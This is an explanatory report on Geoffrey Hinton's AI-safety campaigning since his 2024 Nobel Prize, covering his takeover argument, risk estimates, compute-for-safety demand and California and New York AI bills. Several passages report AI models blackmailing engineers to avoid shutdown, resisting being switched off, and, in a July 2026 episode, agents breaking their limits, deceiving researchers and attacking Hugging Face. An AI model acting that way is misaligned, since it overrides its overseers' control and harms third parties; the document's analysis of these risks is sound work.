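# Geoffrey Hinton's AI safety advocacy after his 2024 Nobel Prize

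## Who Hinton is, what he fears and what the prize changed

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist and emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield of Princeton for work on artificial neural networks. These are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, rather than following rules a programmer wrote. For decades most AI researchers expected the approach to fail. In 2012 Hinton and two of his doctoral students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, which sorted photographs so much better than the existing technology that it "made a huge impact", as he recalled in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. He joined Google in 2013 and later won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In May 2023 he resigned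 from Google to speak freely about the dangers of the technology.

He has been campaigning ever since, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) suggests that he may now be more famous for the campaign than for his science. Whether the campaign has changed what companies and governments do is less clear.

### Before and after the prize

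Hinton supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, before he won the Nobel Prize. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and the Nobel committee announced the physics prize on 8 October, so the prize could not have helped the bill. Hinton gave an interview in Stockholm on 6 December and his banquet speech on 10 December.

Much of Hinton's other advocacy also came before the prize. Fortune (2023) reported that when he left Google, he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He signed open letters about the risk of extinction. In a 2023 talk reported by MIT Sloan, he argued that competition between companies and between countries made the technology inevitable, but that everyone was "in the same boat" and ought to cooperate to prevent an AI takeover. He credits Roger Grosse, a Toronto colleague who works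 on AI safety, with persuading him to go public.

The call from Sweden reached Hinton in a cheap hotel in California at about two in the morning. In the telephone interview that followed, which is part of Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he compared AI with climate change. He said everybody knows the remedy for climate change and lacks only the political will, but he had no such remedy for AI. He said governments could force the big companies to spend a lot more of their resources on safety research (work on keeping AI under human control rather than making it more capable), so that a firm like OpenAI could not put it "on the back burner". He was more specific at a press conference later that day. The University of Toronto's *In his words* reports that he urged many of the best young researchers to go into safety. He also urged governments to make large companies supply the computing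 facilities, an early form of his later demand for a share of computing power.

The press conference became better known for a remark Hinton made barely a minute in. While thanking his students, he said he was "particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman". He meant Sutskever who, as an OpenAI board member, had helped dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman was back within days, and Sutskever soon regretted his part in the dismissal. When a reporter asked Hinton to explain, he said Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits", according to Hetzner (2024) in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud*. OpenAI was then looking to shed its nonprofit status, a plan Hinton later opposed.

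In the telephone interview, Hinton said he hoped the award would make him more credible when he says that language models really do understand what they are saying. That dispute is more scientific than political. By December, strangers were asking him for selfies, and he said the fame would also help when he talked about AI risks. "It will make people take me more seriously," he told the University of Toronto in its article *As his public stature grows*.

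He repeated these worries in his banquet speech in Stockholm, which BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing "short-term profits"* prints in full. He listed dangers already present or close: echo chambers, mass surveillance, phishing, new viruses and weapons that choose their own victims. He asked governments and international organisations to act on these. He also warned about digital beings more intelligent than people. He said there was now evidence that companies "motivated by short-term profits" would not put safety first if they created such beings, but he did not name a company or say what the evidence was. On this point he asked for research into how to prevent such beings from wanting control, but not for a law.

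### Why he thinks people could lose control

Hinton keeps two sorts of danger apart. When criminals use AI for phishing or a propagandist uses it for fake videos, people are still in charge. His larger fear is of AI that takes charge itself. The fullest statement from the Nobel period is in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, and he has added examples since. Put as premises, it goes roughly like this:

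1. AI will become more intelligent than people.
2. An AI system with a goal will form subgoals, meaning steps that help it reach the goal, and staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal.
3. Less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones.
4. So people may lose control.

Hinton's conclusion is weaker than his reputation suggests. In the same interview, he said people are crazy if they claim either that it will all be fine or that an AI takeover is inevitable.

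Some linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky, and some computer scientists, argue against Hinton that chatbots understand nothing and perform a statistical trick. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, objects that systems that learn mainly from text have no working picture of the physical world, so making them bigger will not bring them to human level. Hinton answers the linguists that neural networks handle language far better than anything Chomsky's school has produced. He also says that nearly all leading researchers expect machines to overtake people eventually and disagree mainly about when. LeCun expects it too. Hinton's own guess in December 2024 was a 50% chance within somewhere between four and 19 years. The dispute about understanding probably matters less to the risk than the time he spends on it suggests, because a system could outmanoeuvre people whether or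 not its abilities count as understanding.

Hinton's argument depends mostly on subgoals. In an interview with the *Atlantic*, which Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he gives the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one, he says, would work out that whoever gave the order wanted a better world for people to live in, and would leave them alive. He accepts that more intelligence might therefore solve the problem if the system's main concern were human well-being, but says that at present the main concern of these systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". He thinks even a benevolent superintelligence (AI better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) would often take control away from people, because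 that is how to get things done.

LeCun has a different objection to this step. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that the drive to survive and dominate came from evolution, and that machines, which never evolved, will lack it unless somebody builds it in. Hinton's argument doesn't depend on such a drive, because a system that is switched off cannot finish its task, so staying on is useful whatever the task is. But he sometimes blurs this point. In August 2025 he said that a superintelligence would have a strong desire to survive and gain control (Fortune, 2025).

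In his disagreement with LeCun, Hinton has preferred to point to how AI models behave. In a July 2025 interview, which Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarises, he cited models that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Researchers had staged those situations, so they are evidence of what a model can do under pressure but poor evidence of how often it would do it. He had a better example in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their limits and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hinton stressed that the agents had been instructed to find a way to exploit a software flaw, and that they worked out for themselves how to cooperate and how to deceive the researchers. The victim was not staged this time, and the episode is good evidence for unwanted subgoals, though outmanoeuvring supervisors during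 a task is still a long way from taking over.

Hinton knows of one good exception to the claim that the less intelligent rarely control the more intelligent, which is a baby controlling its mother. He says that it took a lot of evolution to produce that, and that the gap in intelligence is small. A natural objection is that people design AI and could design it to obey, whereas no baby designs its mother. Hinton replies that programmers write only the procedure by which a network learns. The network then extracts its structure from data, and nobody knows exactly how the result works. He likens training to bringing up a child, where a parent's main control is the example they set, and complains that developers train chatbots on everything they can get, including the diaries of serial killers. Hogg (2023) reported in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* that Hinton said a dangerous system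 will talk people out of switching it off.

This is still a generalisation from a handful of cases, all involving evolved creatures. By August 2025 Hinton had turned his exception into a proposal that developers should give AI a "maternal instinct" towards people. How to do that is an open research problem, which is at least consistent with his call for research.

### A figure of 10% to 20%

Hinton puts the chance that AI takes control from humans at 10% to 20%. This estimate became widely known in late December 2024, when he gave it on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme as the chance of human extinction within thirty years. He had previously said 10%.

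Both the event Hinton describes and the period he gives for it have varied since. In July 2025 he spoke of a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). A Chinese account of Hinton's interview about this estimate on the BBC's *Newsnight*, 凤凰网科技's *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026), gives the period as ten years. Hinton said that 10% was not unreasonable and 1% was silly, but added that nobody knows how to make such an estimate. He also said that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps ten or fewer.

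If the risk is spread evenly, 20% over 20 years and 10% over ten both come to about 1% a year, so the two statements agree better than they seem to. But the estimates may be too rough for this calculation. A month before *Newsnight*, Hinton had told CNN that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", as Scribner noted in *Enough predictions* (2026). If nobody can estimate the chance, it is unclear why 1% would be silly. The most charitable reading is that people have no experience of anything smarter than themselves, so nobody knows enough to be confident that the risk is near zero. That would be a fair reason to treat the risk as serious, but not to prefer 10% to 5% or 30%.

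### Huang's attack and the radiologists

Jensen Huang attacked this weakness on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast in September 2026. Huang runs Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, so he has a financial stake in the debate. He said of Hinton that "all of his predictions have been wrong", and that the 10% figure was "not grounded on science" just because it came from a scientist. He also called such predictions hurtful, since they might discourage young people from going to college.

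Hinton replied in the *Guardian* in October. According to Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, he said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing. He added that AI agents escaping their controls and communicating among themselves had sounded like science fiction only a few years earlier, and that now "it's all happened".

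The bus analogy is a decent answer to the complaint about science, because a person can refuse a ride on a rough estimate, whether the risk is 5% or 10%. It describes the choice about AI less well. Someone who stays off a bus loses a few minutes, while forgoing AI would mean losing the medical advances that Hinton himself expects from it. He also does not want everyone to forgo AI. He told the *Atlantic* that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

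Radiology is the obvious test of Hinton's track record as a forecaster. On stage in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning (the use of large neural networks) would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has already run over the edge of the cliff but has not looked down (Fortune, 2026). The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers no pushback, even from the two other prominent AI researchers on the stage. Neural networks had just become known for their success with images, and Hinton's logic seemed compelling.

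Hinton's forecast about radiologists was badly wrong. The Mayo Clinic now has about 400, 55% more than in 2016, and the American College of Radiology expects the national supply to grow by another 26% over 30 years, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). Eight years after the forecast, a young physician writing in The New Republic described the largest shortage of radiologists in history, with scans at some centres backed up for months. The physician also knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's, which gives some support to Huang's point about harm.

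Hinton conceded part of this in May 2025. He told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* adds that he now expects AI and radiologists to read most scans together. The concession is fair but incomplete. His 2016 advice was about whom to train, so it depended on inferring what hospitals would need from what the software could do, and that inference failed. His argument about AI takeover also infers what will happen to people from what AI can do, so the radiology error is some reason to treat that inference with caution.

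The claim about "all of his predictions" is still plainly false. For decades Hinton held, against most of his field, that neural networks would work, and they did. Nor were all his mistakes alarmist. His radiology prediction was premature, but he told the Nobel interviewer that he had always thought superintelligence, which he now fears most, was a long way off, and that he wished he had worried sooner. In November 2026 he warned of an AI "Chernobyl" in an interview with Kennedy (2026), *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*.

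### How to tell whether he had influence

Hinton's influence is a separate question from whether he is right about the danger. Influence here means his counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without his intervention. Nobody can observe what would have happened without him, so the effect has to be inferred from the answers to four questions about each measure he supported.

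- Did he act first? A speech in December cannot explain a decision in September.
- Did the people who made the decision cite him? A governor, judge or senator who names Hinton as a reason is better evidence than a newspaper that puts his name in a headline, though politicians also quote famous scientists in support of what they had already decided.
- Were other causes sufficient? If a bill already had the votes, or a company was already facing a lawsuit and two state attorneys general, his letter may have added nothing.
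- Did the result match what he asked for? A law that requires companies to publish a safety plan is a poor match for a demand that they spend a fixed share of their computing power on safety.

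## What Hinton has asked companies and governments to do

Hinton's interviews and signed letters are good evidence of what he wanted, when he changed his mind, and what a policy would have to contain to match his demands. They can't show whether his demands had any effect, because a person can ask for the same thing for years without anybody acting on it. His most specific demand, and so the easiest to check, concerns compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models.

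### A third of the compute

On the day of the prize in October 2024, Hinton wanted governments to make the big companies spend far more on safety research, but he named no amount. By April 2025 he was saying that companies should use "like a third" of their computing power for it, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. CBS asked the labs mentioned in its report, which included Google, xAI and OpenAI, how much of their computing power went to safety research, and none gave a number. All said that safety was important and that they supported regulation in general, although they had mostly opposed the rules lawmakers had proposed.

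How much compute Hinton is asking for depends on whether he means a third of all a lab's compute or a third of its research compute. Labs use some of their compute for research, including training new models, and some to run finished models for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. For a lab with that split, a third of research compute would be about 17% of the total, compared with 33% for a third of all compute. Hinton's words, as CBS reports them, suggest the larger amount.

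On that reading, a lab with 100 units of compute keeps 67 for everything else, and it would need 150 in total to have 100 for everything else again. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. A lab growing at that rate adds 50% in about three and a half months, so the demand would put it three or four months behind where it would otherwise have been. Companies in a race care about a few months, which is a good reason for governments to impose the rule on all of them at once.

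OpenAI had already made a promise that sounds similar. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control superintelligence. It pledged the team 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years. That amount was fixed, whereas Hinton's third would grow with the company. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. If the 2023 figure is roughly what OpenAI had secured when it made the pledge, 20% is about 20,600 chips, which would be 5.3% of its compute in 2024 and 1.2% in 2025. Another year of fourfold growth would reduce the share to 0.3%. OpenAI may also have been counting chips it had ordered but not received, in which case the percentages would be higher but would shrink just as fast.

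The team apparently never got even that much. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled for compute, and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never delivered the 20%. OpenAI had given outsiders no way to check the pledge. This happened months before Hinton's prize and probably explains why he singled out OpenAI when he spoke of safety being put on the back burner.

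Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes data on how the company divides its compute. Safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The third Hinton has asked for is more than five times that share. If Anthropic uses half its compute to serve customers, which is only a guess, safety gets about 3% of the total, and Hinton's figure is about eleven times that.

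This figure covers one week, and the company calculated it itself. Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share does not measure its overall effort (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). That is a fair objection to Hinton's use of compute as the measure. But Anthropic also gave the best argument for using it. An auditor can count chip-hours much more easily than effort, and Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026).

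### Which work counts as safety

An auditor can't tell from chip-hours what the chips were used for, and much safety work also improves products. Safety researchers contributed a lot to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, but the technique also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. A company required to devote a third of its computing power to safety could meet the target by relabeling this kind of work, without changing what it does.

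Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose strict accounting rules. Companies would log every job, publish a breakdown of their compute use, perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check it. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. They concede that the distinction is hard to define precisely. They think extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. An error of that size could hide Anthropic's entire present safety share, though it would matter much less if a third of compute went to safety.

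Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err on the side of counting too much as capabilities work. Like Dean and Larsen, they want to limit capabilities research, so a strict definition suits their aim better than Hinton's. Under a strict definition, a company would get no credit for some of the most useful safety research, because the findings also improve the model.

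The proposed rule closest to Hinton's demand appeared in August 2026 in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group suggested that the law require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research, starting at around 5% and rising to perhaps 25%. Companies would have to publish the code and results from that share, with limited exceptions, or donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits, so regulators would not have to decide what counts as safety. A company that used the share to improve its products would pay the full cost and give its competitors the benefit. The group admits that companies might keep their best code out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the research less relevant. Even so, this design is better than a percentage requirement alone because it removes much of the reason to cheat.

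### Whether safety research is short of compute

The case for a third also assumes that more compute would produce more safety research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of AI research in general, which he takes from the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Researchers and computing power are each worth less without the other, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas and it is of little use without ideas to test. Nobody has shown that safety research follows the same formula. If it does, raising safety's share of research compute from 6% to a third would multiply its compute by 5.6. With the same number of researchers, safety progress would then rise by a factor of 5.6^0.45, or about 2.2. The rest of the lab's research would fall from 94% of the compute to 67% and slow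 by about 14%. Doubling safety progress seems worth that slowdown, though the gain is much smaller than the increase in compute.

Compute set aside for safety research is more useful if AI systems can do the research themselves, because it then supplies labour as well. There is some evidence that they can. In a demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine copies of its model Claude worked on a safety problem for a combined 800 hours and recovered 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

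However, the nine agents used only about $18,000 of compute. It is encouraging that so little compute can produce a result like this, but a company that can do so is not being held back by a shortage of chips. It is more likely to lack problems with a clear score. Anthropic's demonstration gave the agents a number to improve, but many of the hardest safety questions, such as whether a model is hiding its intentions, have no agreed measure.

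Research also takes judgement about what to try next. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. That is quick progress, but choosing the next step in a project is a narrower task than deciding which safety problems should get the compute.

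On balance, the evidence supports a large increase in compute for safety research, especially for problems that people can already measure, but it doesn't support one third in particular. CBS reports no calculation behind the figure, and "like a third" sounds like a rough way of saying a large share. A rule that began at 5% or 10% and rose as the research proved useful would be consistent with most of Hinton's reasons.

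### Mothers and babies

In July 2025, Hinton said in *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, an episode of the podcast One Decision, that he saw no chance of stopping the development of AI. He said the only hope was to work out how to make a superintelligence that doesn't want to get rid of people. He thought rival countries could cooperate on this, as the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated to prevent nuclear war.

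A month later, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he said developers should stop trying to dominate AI and instead give it "maternal instincts", so that it cares for people as a mother cares for her baby. According to *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025), he added that most such systems would not want to lose those instincts "because they don't want us to die".

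That remark contains the best argument for the proposal. If an AI's goal is people's welfare, the resistance to interference that Hinton fears would protect them, because the system would resist attempts to make it less benevolent. But it would resist correction just as firmly if its goal were slightly wrong, so developers would have to get the instinct right before the system became powerful. The word "most" is also a concern because it allows for exceptions. In the July interview, Hinton answered that the developers with the most resources should build benevolent systems that keep the malicious ones under control.

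Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created the image collection used to test AlexNet, told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame the problem. She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency. LeCun was more receptive, calling the idea a simplified version of his own proposal to build AI that can only pursue the objectives people give it, within fixed limits that include empathy and submission to humans.

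Li's objection is the stronger one. A baby can get its mother to feed it but doesn't decide where the family lives. A maternal superintelligence might likewise keep people safe and still make all the important decisions, so Hinton's proposal is more a plan for surviving a loss of control than for preventing one. It is also incomplete as a demand on companies, because Hinton himself says that nobody knows how to make AI benevolent. For now, a company could comply only by paying for research.

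### A ban on something he says cannot be stopped

In October 2025 Hinton signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Three months earlier, Hinton had said there was no chance of stopping AI.

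The two positions can be reconciled. Most AI is not superintelligence, so a government could ban superintelligence while hospitals went on using other AI. A person can also call for something without expecting to get it. Hinton came close to the first argument in September 2026. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that he told ABC Radio in Australia that nobody knows whether people can control systems more intelligent than themselves, and that it would be foolish to build such systems until somebody has solved this. According to Huxiu's Chinese summary of an interview on 6 October, he rejected the choice between racing ahead and stopping altogether, and said that some companies and countries would slow down and others would not.

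The statement Hinton signed calling for a ban on superintelligence has a practical difficulty that he had pointed out himself. In July 2025, one of the hosts of One Decision suggested a global treaty modelled on nuclear disarmament. Hinton said it would not work, partly because AI does so much good and partly because nobody could monitor a rival's work without access to all its servers, which the rival would never give. The first reason is weaker against a ban limited to superintelligence. The second still applies in full, because a developer could train a forbidden system on the same sort of chips it uses for permitted ones. Enforcing the ban would therefore require a kind of inspection that Hinton had recently said rivals would never allow.

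### Slowing down, and proving safety first

In a partial answer to Hinton's requests, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September 2026 for AI developers to slow down. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. He also wanted the leading companies in democratic countries to agree, with government help, on safety benchmarks and limits on how fast capabilities advance, and then to seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Wood reports that Hinton called Amodei's warning sensible. In the October interview, Hinton gave the plan an A and Amodei's courage an A+.

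After other labs had backed the call, Hinton told the *Atlantic* that a slowdown by the companies was better than nothing, but that the government must have independent evaluators to test models, according to Ma. This differs from Amodei's first step because a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave, or set terms that make their work useless, unless a law prevents it.

Hinton's model for such a law is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires drug makers to show that a product is safe before they sell it. He began making this comparison after a closed briefing for senators in September. According to Huxiu's summary, he wants developers to be required to gather evidence that a model is safe and submit it to independent assessment, whereas companies now release models and deal with the trouble afterwards. Pre-release approval would require much more of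 companies than his original demand, under which a company could spend a third of its compute on safety research, learn that its model was dangerous and sell it anyway.

But approval before release would not cover part of the danger he describes. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them, so such a rule would not have applied. Hinton seems aware of this, since he said in the same interview that a stored model does nothing by itself and that the risk begins when a company runs it, even for a test. The FDA comparison could be extended to testing, because a drug maker also needs permission before it first tests a new drug on people. A similar AI rule would require a company to get its testing conditions approved before it ran a powerful new model at all.

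On 13 October Hinton signed a letter that goes some way in this direction, together with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him and LeCun, and about 400 scientists. Constantin reports that the signatories want a new international organisation to set rules for containing models capable of hacking and to log escapes. This is a smaller request than the ban of a year earlier, and probably more achievable, because governments have an interest in keeping other countries' hacking agents off their networks even if they disagree about superintelligence. The organisation would still depend on companies or governments to report their failures honestly, so it would not fully solve the problem of access to servers.

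In November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). If he is right about the timing, it matters how quickly each of his demands can be met. Governments could need years to create an international body or a licensing agency, but a company could move chips to safety research within weeks.

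## What became of SB 1047 and of OpenAI's restructuring

Two of Hinton's causes have run long enough to have results: California's SB 1047 and the campaign to keep a nonprofit in control of OpenAI. In both cases, officials and companies explained their decisions in dated documents, but such documents rarely make it possible to separate one person's effect from that of their allies. Hinton signed the best-known letter for SB 1047, the letter about OpenAI, and a letter for a later California bill, SB 813. The law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed all three too, so even if any of the letters worked, nobody can tell which signature made the difference.

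### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by further training a covered model, if that training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A researcher at the RAND Corporation told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system met the bill's test.

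A developer's duties came in stages:

- Before training began, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety protocol that included a testing procedure.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or from crimes a model committed with little human supervision.
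- From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and it could not punish employees who told the state about dangers.

The attorney general could have sued a company that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million in compute, those penalties would have been up to $10 million and $30 million. A company able to pay for such a model could probably have absorbed them, but damages could have cost it much more.

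SB 1047 would have let developers judge their own models, so it did not require the kind of pre-release approval Hinton now wants. But its first duties applied before training, so unlike a rule about sales, it would have covered models that a company was still testing.

### Letters for and against

On 7 August 2024, three weeks before the state Assembly passed SB 1047, Hinton and three colleagues wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both houses. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it had no licensing system and relied on companies' own assessments of risk, and they complained that California regulated sandwich shops more heavily than dangerous AI. In a separate statement, included in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing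 Landmark AI Bill* from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Hinton said the risks called for "legislation with real teeth". The two descriptions are compatible if a bill imposes few duties and lets the state enforce them.

In September Hinton also signed a statement by about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They said it was feasible for companies to test whether their best models could cause severe harm. Their statement was probably more useful to the governor than another professor's opinion, because they knew how the companies tested models and some were contradicting their own employers. OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the US Chamber of Commerce and the mayor of San Francisco.

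The opponents' main argument was that SB 1047 regulated the development of models and not their misuse. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, made this argument in a letter with seven other groups. They wrote that a developer cannot control everything its customers do, and that the state could punish people who misuse a model. They also called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical".

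Supporters replied that governments do not wait for misuse before regulating other dangerous industries. Bengio and colleagues cited aircraft and medicines, which became safe because governments and manufacturers worked at it. This argument seems right for the harms the bill addressed. The threat of prison does little to deter someone prepared to kill thousands of people, and when a model acts on its own, there may be no one to punish for misuse. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care, not to control everything their customers did, and it excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

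The opponents had a better case on the evidence, at least in 2024, when nobody could point to a mass-casualty attack that had used such a model. Nobody can now either, but after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 it is harder to call autonomous cyberattacks theoretical. The professors argued that if the risks really were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This argument was weak because a company would have to pay for auditors and paperwork whether or not the risks were real.

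### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, nine days before the Nobel announcement. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) gives three main reasons. First, he argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, so a law based on size could give people a "false sense of security". Second, he objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. Third, he wrote that regulation had to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

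Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. These objections are consistent if Newsom wanted the law to depend on how people use a model rather than on its size. The bill also did not go far enough in one respect. A state agency could have updated the computing threshold every year, but the minimum cost of $100 million could change only with inflation, so the agency could never have extended the law to a cheap, dangerous model. That is still an odd reason to leave expensive models unregulated. A rule based on use would also miss a model that escapes before anyone uses it.

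Hinton had backed the bill before Newsom made his decision, but Newsom mentioned neither him nor the other scientists who supported it in his message. The August letter also cannot explain much of the bill's success in the legislature, because the state Senate had first passed it in May. Newsom did accept two of the supporters' central claims, that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that it might have to act without Congress. He credited Wiener with the first.

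### What came back in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. It covers the largest developers and is mostly about transparency. The main differences are these:

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Disclose the company's risk evaluations |
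| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Enforcement | Civil penalties and damages | Civil penalties, with no new liability for harm |

An earlier version of SB 53 required the audits every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), but the final version dropped them. SB 53 did add a new duty that bears directly on Hinton's fears about deception. A developer must tell the state if it finds that a model has been deceptive about how well its safety controls work and that the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

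SB 53's supporters connect it with the fight over SB 1047. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) traces it to recommendations from a group of experts that Newsom set up after the veto. In Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), one of the bill's sponsors called the signing the end of a "multi-year campaign" and credited Wiener and the advocacy groups. Fei-Fei Li, who helped lead Newsom's group, had publicly opposed SB 1047, so that bill's critics also had some influence on the softer law.

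Less connects Hinton with SB 53. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes eight supporters, including Russell, who repeated the comparison with sandwich shops, but does not quote Hinton. His influence was most plausibly indirect: he helped make SB 1047 prominent, its prominence made it awkward for Newsom to veto it and offer nothing, and the expert group led to SB 53. Each step is believable, but Wiener and the sponsors had started without him, and Bengio, Russell and the employees would still have been involved if he had not.

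In New York, two legislators wrote a similar bill, the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI companies to have safety protocols for severe risks. Their statement, *Sam Altman is Right* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025), cited warnings from "the literal godfathers of AI". This presumably includes Hinton, since the press usually gives that title to him, Bengio and LeCun, and LeCun had opposed SB 1047. However, the statement did not name Hinton, and it centered on a warning from Sam Altman, whose company had also opposed SB 1047.

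Industry groups asked for a veto of New York's RAISE Act, and Anthropic's Jack Clark worried about unclear definitions and the effect on smaller companies, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* urged New Yorkers to call Governor Kathy Hochul and ask her not to cut the bill down to match California's SB 53. Hochul signed it in December 2025 with changes. New York Law Journal (2025) reports that lobbyists failed to extend the deadline for reporting incidents to 15 days, as in California, but did get the law narrowed to more serious conduct.

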